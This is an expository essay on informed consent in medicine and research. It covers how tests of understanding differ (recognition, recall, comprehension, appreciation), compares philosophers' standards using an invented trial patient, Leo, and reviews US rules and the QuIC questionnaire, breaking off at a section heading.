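# Measuring whether people who consent grasp the consequences or only recall the facts

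## Consent, understanding and what a test of it claims to show

Informed consent is permission that a person gives knowingly and freely for something another party will do to them, such as an operation, a course of treatment or a drug trial. During the twentieth century, the demand for it replaced an older medical ethos of trust in the doctor's judgement. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the phrase as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. Without such consent, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is normally impermissible, even when doctors recommend it and the patient would benefit.

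Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers and hospitals often test for it by asking the patient about what the doctor said. They take a good score as a sign that the consent was informed. A good score could mean that the patient understands what the treatment may do to her life and chose with that in mind, but it could also mean that she has a good memory, reads well, or guessed.

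### The elements of consent

Most accounts break consent into five elements: someone tells the person the relevant facts (disclosure), the person takes them in (understanding), nobody coerces or manipulates the choice (voluntariness), the person is able to make this kind of decision (capacity), and the person gives permission (authorisation). Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, give much the same list but call the last element "consent". They remark that there may be more agreement on these elements than on any other topic in the field.

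They also think disclosure is a bad definition of informed consent. A doctor about to undergo a procedure she already knows can give well-informed consent though nobody has explained anything to her, because disclosure is a means to understanding, which she already has.

They distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of other people's control, intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. In the second, the consent satisfies an institution's rules. Their example is Carol, aged nineteen, who gives a kidney to her twin sister after long thought and detailed talks with the transplant team, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Carol has consented in the first sense but not in the second. The more common worry is the opposite case, in which a person signs the form properly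 but understands little of what they are authorising.

Courts have mostly enforced disclosure, which is easier to establish afterwards than what was in the patient's mind. Meisel and Roth (1983) reported in *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent* that they knew of no American court that had expressly required doctors to do more than pass on the relevant information, whether or not the patient understood it. The point of disclosure is understanding, yet on their reading understanding is the element of consent with the weakest legal basis.

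Most tests don't check whether people understand that consenting means authorising something. A person who authorises an act takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out. Faden and Beauchamp hold that there is no informed consent unless the person understands that they are doing this. A patient could know every side effect of a drug and still think that signing the form only confirms that they received the information. Many people seem to be in roughly that position. In a survey of the American public that Faden and Beauchamp cite, people were asked what informed consent means. One of the most common answers was that the patient lets the doctor do whatever he sees fit, and 21 percent of respondents said they had no understanding of the term at all.

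### Four abilities

Capacity and understanding are easily confused. Capacity is what a person is able to do, while understanding, as an element of consent, is what the person actually grasped on this occasion. A capable adult can fail to understand a form by signing it unread. Meisel and Roth noticed that judges have tended to assume that a competent person who receives information will understand it. A test of understanding should be able to show when that assumption is false.

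Assessors of capacity mostly work with four abilities, a scheme that Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, trace to Grisso and Appelbaum. Understanding means taking in the information that bears on the decision, and appreciation means applying that information to one's own situation. Reasoning means weighing the options and their possible consequences in a logically consistent way. The fourth ability is expressing a choice. Some critics find the scheme too cognitive and want it to include values and emotions.

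The hardest distinction is between the first two, understanding and appreciation. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) illustrate it with a trial that assigns treatments at random. Someone who understands randomisation might compare it to a coin flip. Someone who appreciates it might add that she herself could get either the drug or the placebo, and that nobody will choose which. They also insist that capacity is always specific to a decision. The same person may be able to consent to a single interview about an adult day programme but not to a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug, so for them, "she lacks capacity" is incomplete unless it specifies the decision.

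Specialists do not agree on what appreciation means. Kupsch and colleagues compared 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Some designers score appreciation by whether the patient acknowledges the illness and the possible treatments, others by whether the patient can anticipate what a decision might lead to, and several do both. A patient who says "yes, I have this disease, and the drug might help me" meets the first standard without saying anything about what his decision might lead to.

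### One risk, four questions

Suppose a professional violinist reads the sentence "this drug can cause nerve damage" in a consent form for a new drug. An examiner could test her on that sentence in at least four ways.

| What the question tests | The question | The least she needs in order to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | "True or false: this drug can cause nerve damage." | A vague sense of having seen the sentence, or a lucky guess |
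| Recall | "Which side effects did the doctor mention?" | The words "nerve damage", with or without their meaning |
| Comprehension | "What is nerve damage, in your own words, and what might a person who has it find difficult?" | An explanation that could be about anybody |
| Appreciation | "What would nerve damage mean for you?" | The thought that she may lose the feeling in her fingertips, and what follows for her playing |

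Recognition is picking out a correct statement when one sees it. Recall is producing the fact from memory. Comprehension is being able to explain the fact in one's own words and draw simple inferences from it. Appreciation is believing that the fact applies to oneself and seeing what it would mean for one's own life or affairs. A person grasps the consequences when she both comprehends and appreciates the facts, and shows this by using them to predict or decide in her own case.

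The first question is closed-ended, with fixed answers to choose from, so guessing can raise a person's score. Someone who knows six answers out of ten on a true-false quiz and guesses the other four will score eight on average. The other three questions are open-ended, so people have to answer in their own words.

The violinist example comes from *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to make a somewhat different point. In that paper, the violinist grossly underestimates the likelihood of nerve damage, a mistake that matters even more if she could have had a routine treatment without that side effect. Her error is about probability, so the table's test of appreciation would not catch it. She might describe in detail what numb fingers would do to her career and still join the trial because she thinks the risk is negligible.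 An examiner who wants to know whether she grasps the consequences therefore has to ask how likely she thinks the damage is and whether that estimate affected her choice.

People do pass the earlier questions and fail the last. Heynemann and colleagues revisit the roughly forty-year-old study that first described the therapeutic misconception, a trial participant's belief that the trial is designed around his or her own treatment needs. Participants in that study could describe randomisation, blinding and placebos in the abstract. An interviewer asked one of them, who would have passed a quiz on trial design, how he or she would come to receive a particular treatment. The participant replied, "I hope it isn't by chance", and added that each participant would probably get the medication he or she needed.

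Someone can reach the highest of the four levels, though, without having all the lower ones. A violinist who turned the drug down because she grasped what a side effect could mean for her hands may be unable to recall the name of that side effect six months later.

### What researchers have meant by "understanding"

Consent researchers divide the subject differently. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* (Bossert and Strech, 2017), the best-organised of their schemes, separates three things. Objective understanding is correct knowledge of certain facts after reading the consent documents. Subjective understanding is the reader's impression of having understood. General understandability is the reader's impression of how easy other people would find the text.

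Their aim is to improve documents, and all three are useful for that. A reader who says "I got lost in this paragraph" tells the writer where to revise, which a score of seven out of ten does not. A highly educated test reader may find the text easy and still warn, correctly, that most patients will not. The subjective measure is much weaker as evidence that a given person understood, since people can feel sure and be wrong.

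Bossert and Strech distinguish understanding from knowledge and memory. On their view, understanding comes first, knowledge results from it, and memory may or may not preserve the knowledge. But their category of objective understanding blurs this distinction, because the methods they list for measuring it are "knowledge or memory tests", given by standardised questionnaire or interview or by asking people to rephrase the facts. The category therefore combines recognition, recall and comprehension, and appreciation has no separate category. They concede that their definition is open to dispute, and they cite an earlier review by Sand and colleagues, which found that the word "understanding" was used for several distinct concepts.

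### What the early studies could not show

Meisel and Roth, a law professor and a psychiatrist, had made a harsher version of this complaint in 1983. Their bibliography lists 106 empirical studies of consent. With some exceptions, they judged the literature as a whole to be "worse than anecdote and speculation", because its scientific appearance could mislead lawmakers.

Meisel and Roth found that few if any of the investigators had said what they meant by understanding. Most had used classroom methods, such as true-false and multiple-choice tests, and had measured how much patients retained. Meisel and Roth classify closed-ended questionnaires as tests of recall, though many of them more strictly test recognition. In a widely noticed study, Robinson and Merav taped their consent conversations with twenty heart-surgery patients and interviewed the same patients four to six months after the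 operation. Even with prompting and an item-by-item review, the patients could remember only 42 percent of what the surgeons had covered. Forgetting months later does not show that the patients failed to understand when they consented, and Robinson and Merav themselves believed that their patients had understood at the time.

The recall studies had problems besides timing. None had a control group, so nobody could say whether patients forgot more than anyone else would have. Many investigators were doctors studying their own patients, and so their own conduct. Others put hypothetical decisions to people who had nothing at stake. Hardly anyone recorded what the doctors said. When Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients shortly before treatment, only 59 percent could list a single major risk and 27 percent could name one alternative treatment. Such low scores would also be expected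 if the doctors had never discussed alternatives and the investigators had assumed they did because of a line in the consent form.

For these reasons Meisel and Roth held that the studies could not settle whether informed consent is feasible. A low score might reflect poor comprehension, poor explanation, no explanation, or ordinary forgetting. High scores were no easier to interpret. In a study of genetic counselling by Leonard, Chase and Childs, "many parents who gave correct answers did not understand them". In a footnote, Meisel and Roth quote Meisel's point, from an earlier paper, that failing to recall something moments after hearing it is evidence of not having understood it, but being able to repeat it is not evidence of having understood it.

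Most of this criticism holds up, but one part is too sweeping. Meisel and Roth say that what people recall weeks or months later is irrelevant, or nearly so, to whether their consent was informed. That seems right for a single operation, but less so when consent has to continue over time. A trial participant may withdraw at any time, and one who has forgotten this right can't use it.

The dispute involves two separate properties of a test, reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if the same person gets about the same score on a second sitting when nothing has changed, and if two examiners marking the same answer agree. Construct validity is evidence that a test measures what it is named after rather than something else, such as memory or schooling. A test on the spelling of drug names would be very reliable but useless as a measure of understanding. In consent research, open-ended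 interviews are less reliable than a quiz with an answer key because they leave more to the examiner's judgement, but Meisel and Roth thought the interviews probably came closer to measuring understanding.

Construct validity is the harder of the two to establish because it takes many pieces of indirect evidence. If a test measures grasp of consequences, people with high scores should be better at predicting what will happen in their own case, and scores should not simply follow years of education. One study in the 1983 review found that patients without a college education took in less of what they heard than patients with one. This finding alone doesn't show whether they understood less or the test favored people who are used to taking tests.

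Newer instruments have the same problem. Closed-ended quizzes such as the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire and structured interviews such as the MacArthur competence tools are far more carefully designed than the home-made tests of the 1970s. But for the treatment-decision instruments that Kupsch and colleagues reviewed, developers usually reported how well raters agreed and often little else about reliability. There is no agreed gold standard for validity. Developers have compared their scores with expert judgement or with established tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a brief screening test of cognition. Critics consider that test unsuitable for the purpose because, as Largent and colleagues explain, cognition correlates with the capacity to decide but is not the same thing.

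### Delegation

Consenting to treatment is one way of giving another party the authority to act. Faden and Beauchamp point out that people can give this authority narrowly, for one carefully described procedure, or broadly, within general guidelines; a patient could even autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the treatment decisions. People now make similar transfers to AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. The person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts is its principal. A compounding delegation is a transfer of tasks or authority in which each step makes further transfers likelier or larger. For example, a café owner lets an agent reorder the milk, finds that all the supplier messages now pass through it, and so lets it order everything and later pick the suppliers. A hard-to-reverse delegation is one that becomes difficult or impossible to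 take back, for example because skills or alternatives are lost. Suppose a small firm gives its bookkeeping to an agent and closes the bookkeeper's post; three years later, nobody there can check the accounts. The violinist's risk was on the form she signed, but no form listed the café owner's last transfer when she made the first, so she would have had to predict it to take it into account.

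## How much a person must grasp for consent to count

How much understanding consent requires determines whether the café owner had to foresee that last transfer for her first permission to count. Philosophers disagree about the requirement, and each view implies a different test. Some hold that consent fails when a person doesn't grasp the main consequences. Others think consent can be valid even when the person misses most of them. L. A. Paul has argued that nobody can fully grasp certain consequences until they happen.

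An invented patient makes it easier to compare standards of understanding. Leo is sixty-one and has an irregular heartbeat, which raises his risk of a stroke. His cardiologist invites him into a trial that randomly assigns people to a new blood thinner or the usual one. The consent form says that about two in a hundred people on the new drug will have a serious bleed, and that some of these bleeds are in the brain. The next day, Leo can repeat the figure and explain what a brain bleed is, but he doesn't think it could happen to him. He says that bleeds happen to frail people and that his cardiologist would never have suggested the trial if it could hurt him, and he signs the form.

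Real trials probably include plenty of people like Leo. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey by Joffe and colleagues in which 64 percent of American cancer patients in trials failed to identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, consent is valid only if people understand the things that researchers must tell them. They find this view in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of principles for American research. If the view is right, a good deal of research on competent adults goes ahead without valid consent, which most ethicists would call a serious wrong. Millum and Bromwich would then expect an outcry, and a halt to trials until researchers could screen out people who didn't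 understand, but the reaction has been muted. Either the profession is complacent or few people hold the standard view once they see what it implies.

### Substantial understanding

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp treat consent as an act of authorising, so they hold that a person must substantially understand what he authorises. This includes the procedure and its foreseeable consequences. Millum and Bromwich describe the resulting standard as requiring him to understand the facts about the research that he himself would consider relevant to his decision. A violinist would therefore need to understand a small risk to the fingertips, but Leo may not.

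The word "substantially" matters because nobody could explain the exact probability of every harm. Millum and Bromwich, who reject the view, suggest a charitable reading on which people need a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are. Leo has that rough idea about patients in general, but he is wrong about whether he himself might bleed, which is what bears on his decision. If the truth would have made him hesitate, he has not authorised the risk he is running. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, his consent is not informed, even though his paperwork is complete.

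The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso make a related demand in their account of capacity, which includes appreciation as one of four abilities. A 1978 Tennessee case shows why someone might require appreciation. Mary Northern was seventy-two and had gangrene in both feet, and her doctors wanted to amputate to save her life. She was lucid about most things, but she insisted that her feet were only black with soot and would get better. The appeal judges were prepared to respect a decision to die rather than lose her feet, but they concluded that she had not made one, because she expected to keep her feet and live. Even if Northern had learned to recite the risk of gangrene perfectly, her refusal would have been no better informed.

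In Appelbaum and Grisso's 1998 guide to assessing competence, a false belief counts against a patient only if it is substantially irrational, stems from impaired thinking or emotion, and bears on the decision. Leo's belief bears on the decision, but it is hardly a symptom of impairment, since healthy people often expect misfortune to happen to other people and his trust in his doctor is ordinary. An assessor who followed the guide would probably find him competent, but he may still not have understood on this occasion. Appelbaum thinks competent people can fail to understand, and in 1982 he and his colleagues named one such failure, the therapeutic misconception, as a problem for consent to research.

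Experts who accept a demanding standard tend to waver when they have to apply it. Millum and Bromwich recount a study by Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) of consent to biobanks, which store blood and tissue for later research. A panel of experts agreed on a set of facts that donors had to understand for their consent to be valid. A third of prospective donors still missed at least one of these facts after reviewing the information and retaking the test. When the panel saw this result, there were several facts for which more than 30 percent of members were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. In interviews, many could not reconcile this with their own views on informed consent.

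That is a problem for the position, though it comes from a low-risk case. Misunderstanding something will rarely do a biobank donor much harm. The same experts might well have turned Leo away.

### Consent without comprehension

In a 2003 article in *The Lancet*, Gopal Sreenivasan argued that enforcing comprehension would endanger valuable research, because investigators find it hard to get enough people to comprehend the standard disclosure. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) reconstructs and criticises his argument. Anyone who wants to enforce comprehension needs an impressive justification, and the plausible one is that people who understand a trial can protect their own interests. But if a trial has passed ethical review, is beyond the first phase of human testing, and offers each participant benefits that outweigh her risks, joining is in her clinical interests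 whether or not she knows the odds. Sreenivasan concludes that her consent can be "perfectly valid" even if she has the risks and benefits wrong.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that the standard view, on which valid consent requires comprehension, confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard, wrongly makes investigators wholly responsible for whether participants comprehend, and would force the termination of many otherwise ethical studies. The first objection has had the most influence on later writers. Investigators should explain a study in the hope that participants will understand it, but it doesn't follow that consent is void whenever they don't.

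On this argument, whether Leo's consent counts depends on the trial. If a committee has competently judged that the new drug's likely benefit to a man in his condition outweighs its bleeding risk, his mistake doesn't matter, because his lazy inference that nobody would offer him something bad for him is more or less correct.

Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify. Even when a trial compares two accepted treatments and doctors honestly disagree about which is better, taking part is usually riskier than an ordinary visit to a doctor, because researchers collect data through added blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures that carry risks and don't benefit the participant. Some studies of routine practice need no such extras and do qualify, but participants in them who believe that their care serves their own good are right, so they have no therapeutic misconception to excuse.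 If Leo's trial adds a monthly blood draw for research, Bromwich would say that it falls outside Sreenivasan's set, which she thinks is empty.

Her count depends on comparing each trial with standard care. Sreenivasan, as she quotes him, asks whether the ratio is favourable when only direct benefit to the participant is counted. A trial could meet that condition and still be slightly riskier than ordinary treatment, or it could offer treatment to people who would otherwise get none, so the set is probably small rather than empty.

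Sreenivasan makes the more radical suggestion that such trials accept consent given without understanding, just as everyone accepts refusal without understanding. Bromwich's reply is convincing. Someone who refuses without understanding may miss a benefit, but nobody has touched her body. If she agrees without understanding and a doctor goes ahead, the doctor intrudes on her body without real permission. So a person must understand something to consent, but this reply doesn't settle whether she must understand the risks.

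Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer focus on the researcher's conduct rather than the participant's state of mind. On their "fair transaction" view, a researcher may rely on someone's agreement if she has treated him fairly and responded reasonably to what he said. PRIM&R, an American association of research-ethics professionals, explains in a tribute to Wertheimer that, in practice, the effort put into assessing consent should be reasonable given a study's risks and benefits. Leo's cardiologist has heard him say that the trial couldn't hurt him. Because a brain bleed might kill him, she can hardly rely on his signature without talking to him again.

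### What researchers must tell and what participants must understand

David Wendler and Christine Grady keep the link between understanding and interests but ask exactly what a participant must understand to see that she is in research. They answer that she must know that she is contributing to a project meant to produce knowledge for the benefit of others, that the investigators will rely on her contribution, and how much taking part will change what she does and what happens to her.

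That list is much shorter than the 26 items of information in the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), an international body that publishes research-ethics standards. Leo still doesn't meet the shorter standard, because it includes what may happen to him, and he has that wrong. Millum and Bromwich read Wendler and Grady as requiring participants to understand serious side effects, because side effects bear on their interests.

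Millum and Bromwich do not include risk among the things a person must understand to consent. They distinguish two ways consent can go wrong. A researcher can control a person's decision by hiding or twisting information, which disclosure is meant to prevent. A person can also fail to consent at all, as in their example of a patient who mishears his doctor. She asks to draw his blood, he thinks she is asking whether traffic on the highway was bad, and he says yes. He has not consented to the blood draw. To consent, he would have to understand that she is asking for his permission, how to give or refuse it, and what she proposes to do.

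A patient can consent to a blood draw without knowing why the nurse wants the blood or what the risks are. People lend a car for an hour without knowing what the borrower needs it for. Knowing what an act is also differs from knowing its risks, since a person who has identified the act can still sensibly ask, "What are the risks of that?" The scope of the permission comes partly from context. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a small tube from the arm, and his words would not justify her taking two pints.

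The duty to disclose is much wider. A researcher must tell a person what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to his decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. Millum and Bromwich illustrate this with the headache that follows a lumbar puncture in up to a third of patients. If a doctor doesn't mention it, most people will infer that there is no such risk, and she will have deceived them even if she only wanted to spare them worry.

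Millum and Bromwich's main argument for keeping the two requirements apart compares two cases. A drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. In both cases, a researcher tells a participant about A and B and warns him that there may be unknown risks. He understands all of this and agrees. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't tell him. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, yet he understands the same things in both and is equally able, or unable, to protect himself. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the difference must lie in her control over him rather than in his understanding.

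A defender of the older view can reply that the participant's beliefs are less accurate in one case than in the other. He presumably thinks she has told him every serious risk she knows about, which is true if she is ignorant of C but false if she is hiding it. Most people would consider that difference highly relevant. The two cases therefore support a separate duty of disclosure, but they don't quite prove that understanding of risk is irrelevant. They do show that people can validly consent to risks nobody has identified yet, and any theory has to allow for that if research is to be possible.

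By Millum and Bromwich's standard, Leo's consent is valid. He knows that the cardiologist is asking for his permission, how to refuse, and that he will be taking a new drug. The form included the risk of bleeds, and the only doubt is about how it explained that risk. Millum and Bromwich hold that researchers risk exercising illegitimate control if they keep explaining things in ways they know don't work when better ways are available. If earlier trials had shown that patients who read "two in a hundred" assumed the bleeds would happen to somebody else, the cardiologist would need to explain the risk differently.

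Many readers will feel that this lets researchers off too easily, and Millum and Bromwich give the hardest case themselves. Billy has epilepsy that drugs don't control, and he is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He knows surgeons will open his skull, but he stared out of the window during the explanation and barely skimmed the form. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong, which they explain by a second duty, to help people decide well, that grows stronger as the stakes rise. On their account, a researcher who ignores this duty fails Billy professionally but does not violate his rights. They add that researchers should sometimes test what people like Billy understand.

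### Consequences that nobody can imagine beforehand

Paul's work raises a difficulty that would remain even if Leo believed that a bleed could happen to him. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about rational choice rather than consent. In the ordinary picture of rational choice, a person judges how good or bad each possible outcome would be for her, weights that value by its probability, and picks the option with the best total. Paul argues that for some choices a person can't judge how good or bad an outcome would be, because it involves an experience unlike any she has had, and she can't know what it is like until she has it. Some of these experiences also change what she cares about, so she later judges the result by different standards from those she had when she chose.

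Paul gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they assure you that it is marvellous and that you can't understand it as a human. They might be right, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and you can't check their report against your own tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is like this in the relevant respects. Prospective parents can read about sleepless nights and still not know what loving their child will be like for them, or what they will want afterwards.

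Suppose the cardiologist persuades Leo, who had put his own chance at nearly zero, that it is two in a hundred, the same as anyone else's. Suppose too that one possible result is losing the ability to speak. Leo now has the probability right, but he still can't judge how bad that result would be for him. Although he can list the things he would no longer be able to do, he has never lived without language and can't say how much he would mind once he did.

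Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has replied that a person can treat an unknown value like any other unknown quantity. If Leo thinks it equally likely that he would rate life after such a bleed at 40 or 80 on a scale of 100, he can use the average, 60. He could base those guesses on what people who have lost their speech report. Paul worries that someone who makes a life-changing decision from other people's averages is no longer deciding from her own point of view. She suggests deciding instead by whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. That advice suits parenthood better than a side effect, which people risk without wanting to experience it. Pettigrew's method seems more sensible for Leo, even if it leaves him with a rough number and no feeling for how good or bad that life would be.

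People can consent to transformative consequences. Most of us think, for example, that a patient can consent to an amputation. If a participant can consent to risks that no scientist has discovered, he can presumably also consent to an outcome he can't imagine experiencing, provided he knows that he can't. Paul's argument limits what a test before the choice can show. An examiner can find out whether Leo has the facts, applies them to himself and recognises that he can't imagine part of the outcome, but she can't test whether he knows what the outcome would be like.

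### What American research rules require

The main American regulation, the Common Rule, takes no position in this dispute. It dates from 1991 and covers research that federal agencies support. Principles from the Belmont Report served as a foundation for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Belmont Report makes investigators "responsible for ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information" and describes an oral or written test as sometimes suitable.

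Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) is worded more cautiously. Investigators must use language the person can understand and provide the information a reasonable person would want, with a chance to discuss it and enough opportunity to consider whether to take part. The consent must open with a short presentation of the key information, in a form that "facilitates comprehension". As a whole, it must do more than list isolated facts and must help the person understand why one might or might not want to join. These requirements all concern how the information is presented. The section does not require investigators to check whether the person has understood, and it sets no pass mark. Leo's cardiologist could meet every requirement while Leo still believed that the risk of bleeding did not apply to him.

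The government introduced the provisions on key information in a revision announced in 2017. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, welcomed them in 2018 because consent form writing had become stagnant, with most clinical forms simply listing the elements of consent in the same order as the regulation. Millum and Bromwich similarly argue that long forms full of legal language look like a website's terms and conditions, which people accept without reading, so the format suggests to participants that reading is optional.

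Regulators have since given advice on helping people understand, mostly through the design of the consent form. The main document is a 2024 draft from the Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*. It recommends plain language, a key-information section of no more than a few pages, and boxes or "bubbles" that each hold one topic. Part of the evidence for the boxes is an experiment in which consumers understood prescription-drug information better in a simple boxed format. The sample form compares random assignment to a coin flip and tells the reader that neither he nor his doctors can choose his group. It also addresses him directly: "If you take product X, you have a chance of side effects". This wording encourages him to apply the risk to himself, but the draft doesn't recommend checking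 whether he did. It suggests having people unfamiliar with the research review the form in advance, though the regulators call this "not required" and it would test the form rather than the participant's understanding.

The draft is also not binding. In February 2026, the FDA still listed it as a draft, "not for implementation". The agency finalised a more general guidance on informed consent in August 2023. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Informed Consent*, that guidance treats consent as a process in which researchers inform people, help them understand and give them time for questions, and a signature alone is not enough.

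International guidelines set a higher standard on paper. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor should seek consent only after ensuring that the person has understood, and the CIOMS guidelines require researchers to ensure adequate understanding. To meet these standards, an investigator would have to find out what Leo thinks and decide what to ask him.

### The test that each position would accept

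The questions below are worked out from each position's premises, with Leo as the person answering.

| Position | What the examiner would ask | What would count as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faden and Beauchamp | "What would you be agreeing to, and which of its possible consequences matter to you?" | A roughly accurate account of the consequences he cares about, including his own chance of a bleed |
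| Appelbaum and Grisso | "Do you think you could have a bleed? Why, or why not?" | Reasons that don't come from delusion or some other impairment, even if they are too hopeful |
| Sreenivasan, for a trial that is good for the participant anyway | "What does it mean to agree, and what will we do to you?" | A basic description, such as "I'll take your pills and have blood tests" |
| Wendler and Grady | "Whom is this study meant to help, and how could it change what happens to you?" | Other patients, in the future, and a true account of what he may face |
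| Millum and Bromwich, for validity | "What are you allowing us to do, and how would you say no?" | Knowing that he is giving permission, for what, and how to refuse |
| Paul, extended from choice to consent | "Which of these outcomes can you not picture living with?" | Recognising that he can't judge some of them from the inside |

Leo's beliefs would pass some of these tests and fail others. In a risky trial, Millum and Bromwich differ less from Faden and Beauchamp in practice, because on either view the duty to help people decide well gives the cardiologist a reason to ask Leo about his own chance of a bleed. But if he still gives the wrong answer after a third explanation, Faden and Beauchamp would say she doesn't have his informed consent, while Millum and Bromwich would say she does, and must decide whether the danger to him is great enough to turn him away anyway.

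A true-false quiz on everything in the consent form suits none of the six. It would exclude people whom Sreenivasan or Millum and Bromwich would accept, because they missed facts they didn't need, but Leo could get full marks.

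## Questionnaires and true-false quizzes

Researchers usually test whether people like Leo understood a trial with a questionnaire, most often the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC). Steven Joffe and colleagues introduced it in 2001, when most investigators still wrote their own questions about their own trials and nobody could compare the results. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies and listed 16 that used QuIC unchanged and 13 that used a modified version. A Swedish study from 2025, *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, adapted the statements so that men who had turned down a prostate cancer trial could answer them too.

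The QuIC also produced the finding that 64 percent of American cancer patients in trials failed to identify the added risk. How much this shows depends on the questions and how Joffe and colleagues scored the answers.

### How QuIC works

Joffe and colleagues identified 13 domains of facts that American regulations require researchers to disclose: that the treatment is part of research, the purpose of the research, how long it lasts, the procedures, which of them are experimental, the risks, the benefits to the patient, the benefits to others, the alternatives, confidentiality, who pays for injuries, whom to contact, and the freedom to refuse or leave. They wrote 20 statements, drawing on a consent form template that the US National Cancer Institute had recently published. The patient marks each statement "agree", "unsure" or "disagree".

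Nobody answers all 20 statements, because some apply only to certain kinds of trial. Schumacher, Sikov and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials*, count six of these and 14 that suit any trial. A patient in a phase III trial, which typically compares a new treatment with the usual one, answers 16. Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, print all 16 in the version they gave to pregnant women with diabetes in Galway, Ireland.

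A right answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0. The researcher averages the points within each domain and then averages the domains, so every domain has the same weight. A patient gains as much by knowing that the form lists a contact person as by knowing that the trial adds risk. A patient who answers "unsure" to every question scores 50, and one who guesses randomly between "agree" and "disagree" also scores 50 on average, so a score of 75 is only halfway between knowing nothing and knowing everything.

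In a separate second part of QuIC, patients rate their own understanding of 14 topics, one for each domain and one for the trial as a whole, from 1 ("I did not understand this at all") to 5 ("I understood this very well"). The researcher takes the average, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25, so an average of 4.5 becomes 87.5 out of 100.

### The Boston survey

Joffe and colleagues sent the questionnaire to 287 adults who had just joined cancer trials at three affiliated hospitals in Boston, and 207 replied, typically about two weeks after signing. The people who didn't reply tended to be sicker. The mean score was 79.7, and the mean self-rating was 87.8. (A second account of the same survey, from the same year, gives a mean score of 77.8, probably because it doesn't score exactly the same set of statements. Later researchers usually quote that one.)

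The mean score was nearly 80 out of 100 overall, but 59.4 on five statements about how research differs from ordinary treatment, where the therapeutic misconception would show up. That is not much better than answering "unsure" to all five. Joffe and colleagues also gave the statements to the clinicians who had obtained the patients' consent, and 61 of them answered. The table shows the share of these patients, the clinicians and the Galway women who answered correctly.

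| Statement, shortened | Right answer | Boston patients | Boston clinicians | Galway women (15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials are mainly done to improve treatment for future patients | Agree | 75% | 46% | 100% |
| Everything in my trial is standard for my condition | Disagree | 26% | 80% | 0% |
| The treatment under study has been proven best | Disagree | 30% | 82% | 0% |
| My trial adds no risks or discomforts to those of standard treatment | Disagree | 37% | 71% | 13% |
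| I may get no direct medical benefit | Agree | 71% | 95% | 100% |

The 64 percent who failed to identify the added risk include two different groups. About 38 percent of the Boston patients agreed that their trial carried no added risk, which is a false belief. The other 26 percent ticked "unsure", which may have been an honest report of not knowing. A doctor would want to talk to each group differently.

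The clinicians averaged about 92, well above the patients. This counts in QuIC's favour, since people who run trials ought to do better on such a test. Yet fewer than half of the clinicians agreed that trials are mainly for future patients. Joffe and colleagues conclude that many clinicians share their patients' misconception. That may be so, but an oncologist who offers a trial because the patient has no other options could reasonably say that its main purpose depends on whom you ask. Four clinicians left some statements blank and wrote that the answer depended on the context.

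Some of the other statements are ambiguous in ways that affect the scores. In phase III trials, some patients get the experimental treatment and some get the standard one. Among the Boston patients, 18 of 29 in the standard groups agreed that everything in "my clinical trial" was standard, compared with 10 of 29 in the experimental groups. A patient on the standard drug who agrees has probably understood her own treatment and read "my trial" as "my part of it". Another statement is that the patient's doctors offered no alternatives to the trial. The answer scored as correct is "disagree", so a patient whose doctors offered none loses points for answering truthfully.

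Joffe and colleagues checked QuIC's reliability by having some patients answer it twice. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 17 people took part, so a rough calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.85 for the true figure. Even if 0.66 is right, one person's score would typically be off by five or six points, because scores in the survey had a standard deviation of about 9. That is precise enough for comparing two large groups of patients, but not for a hospital that wants to turn away everyone who scores below 75.

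### What you score if you agree with everything

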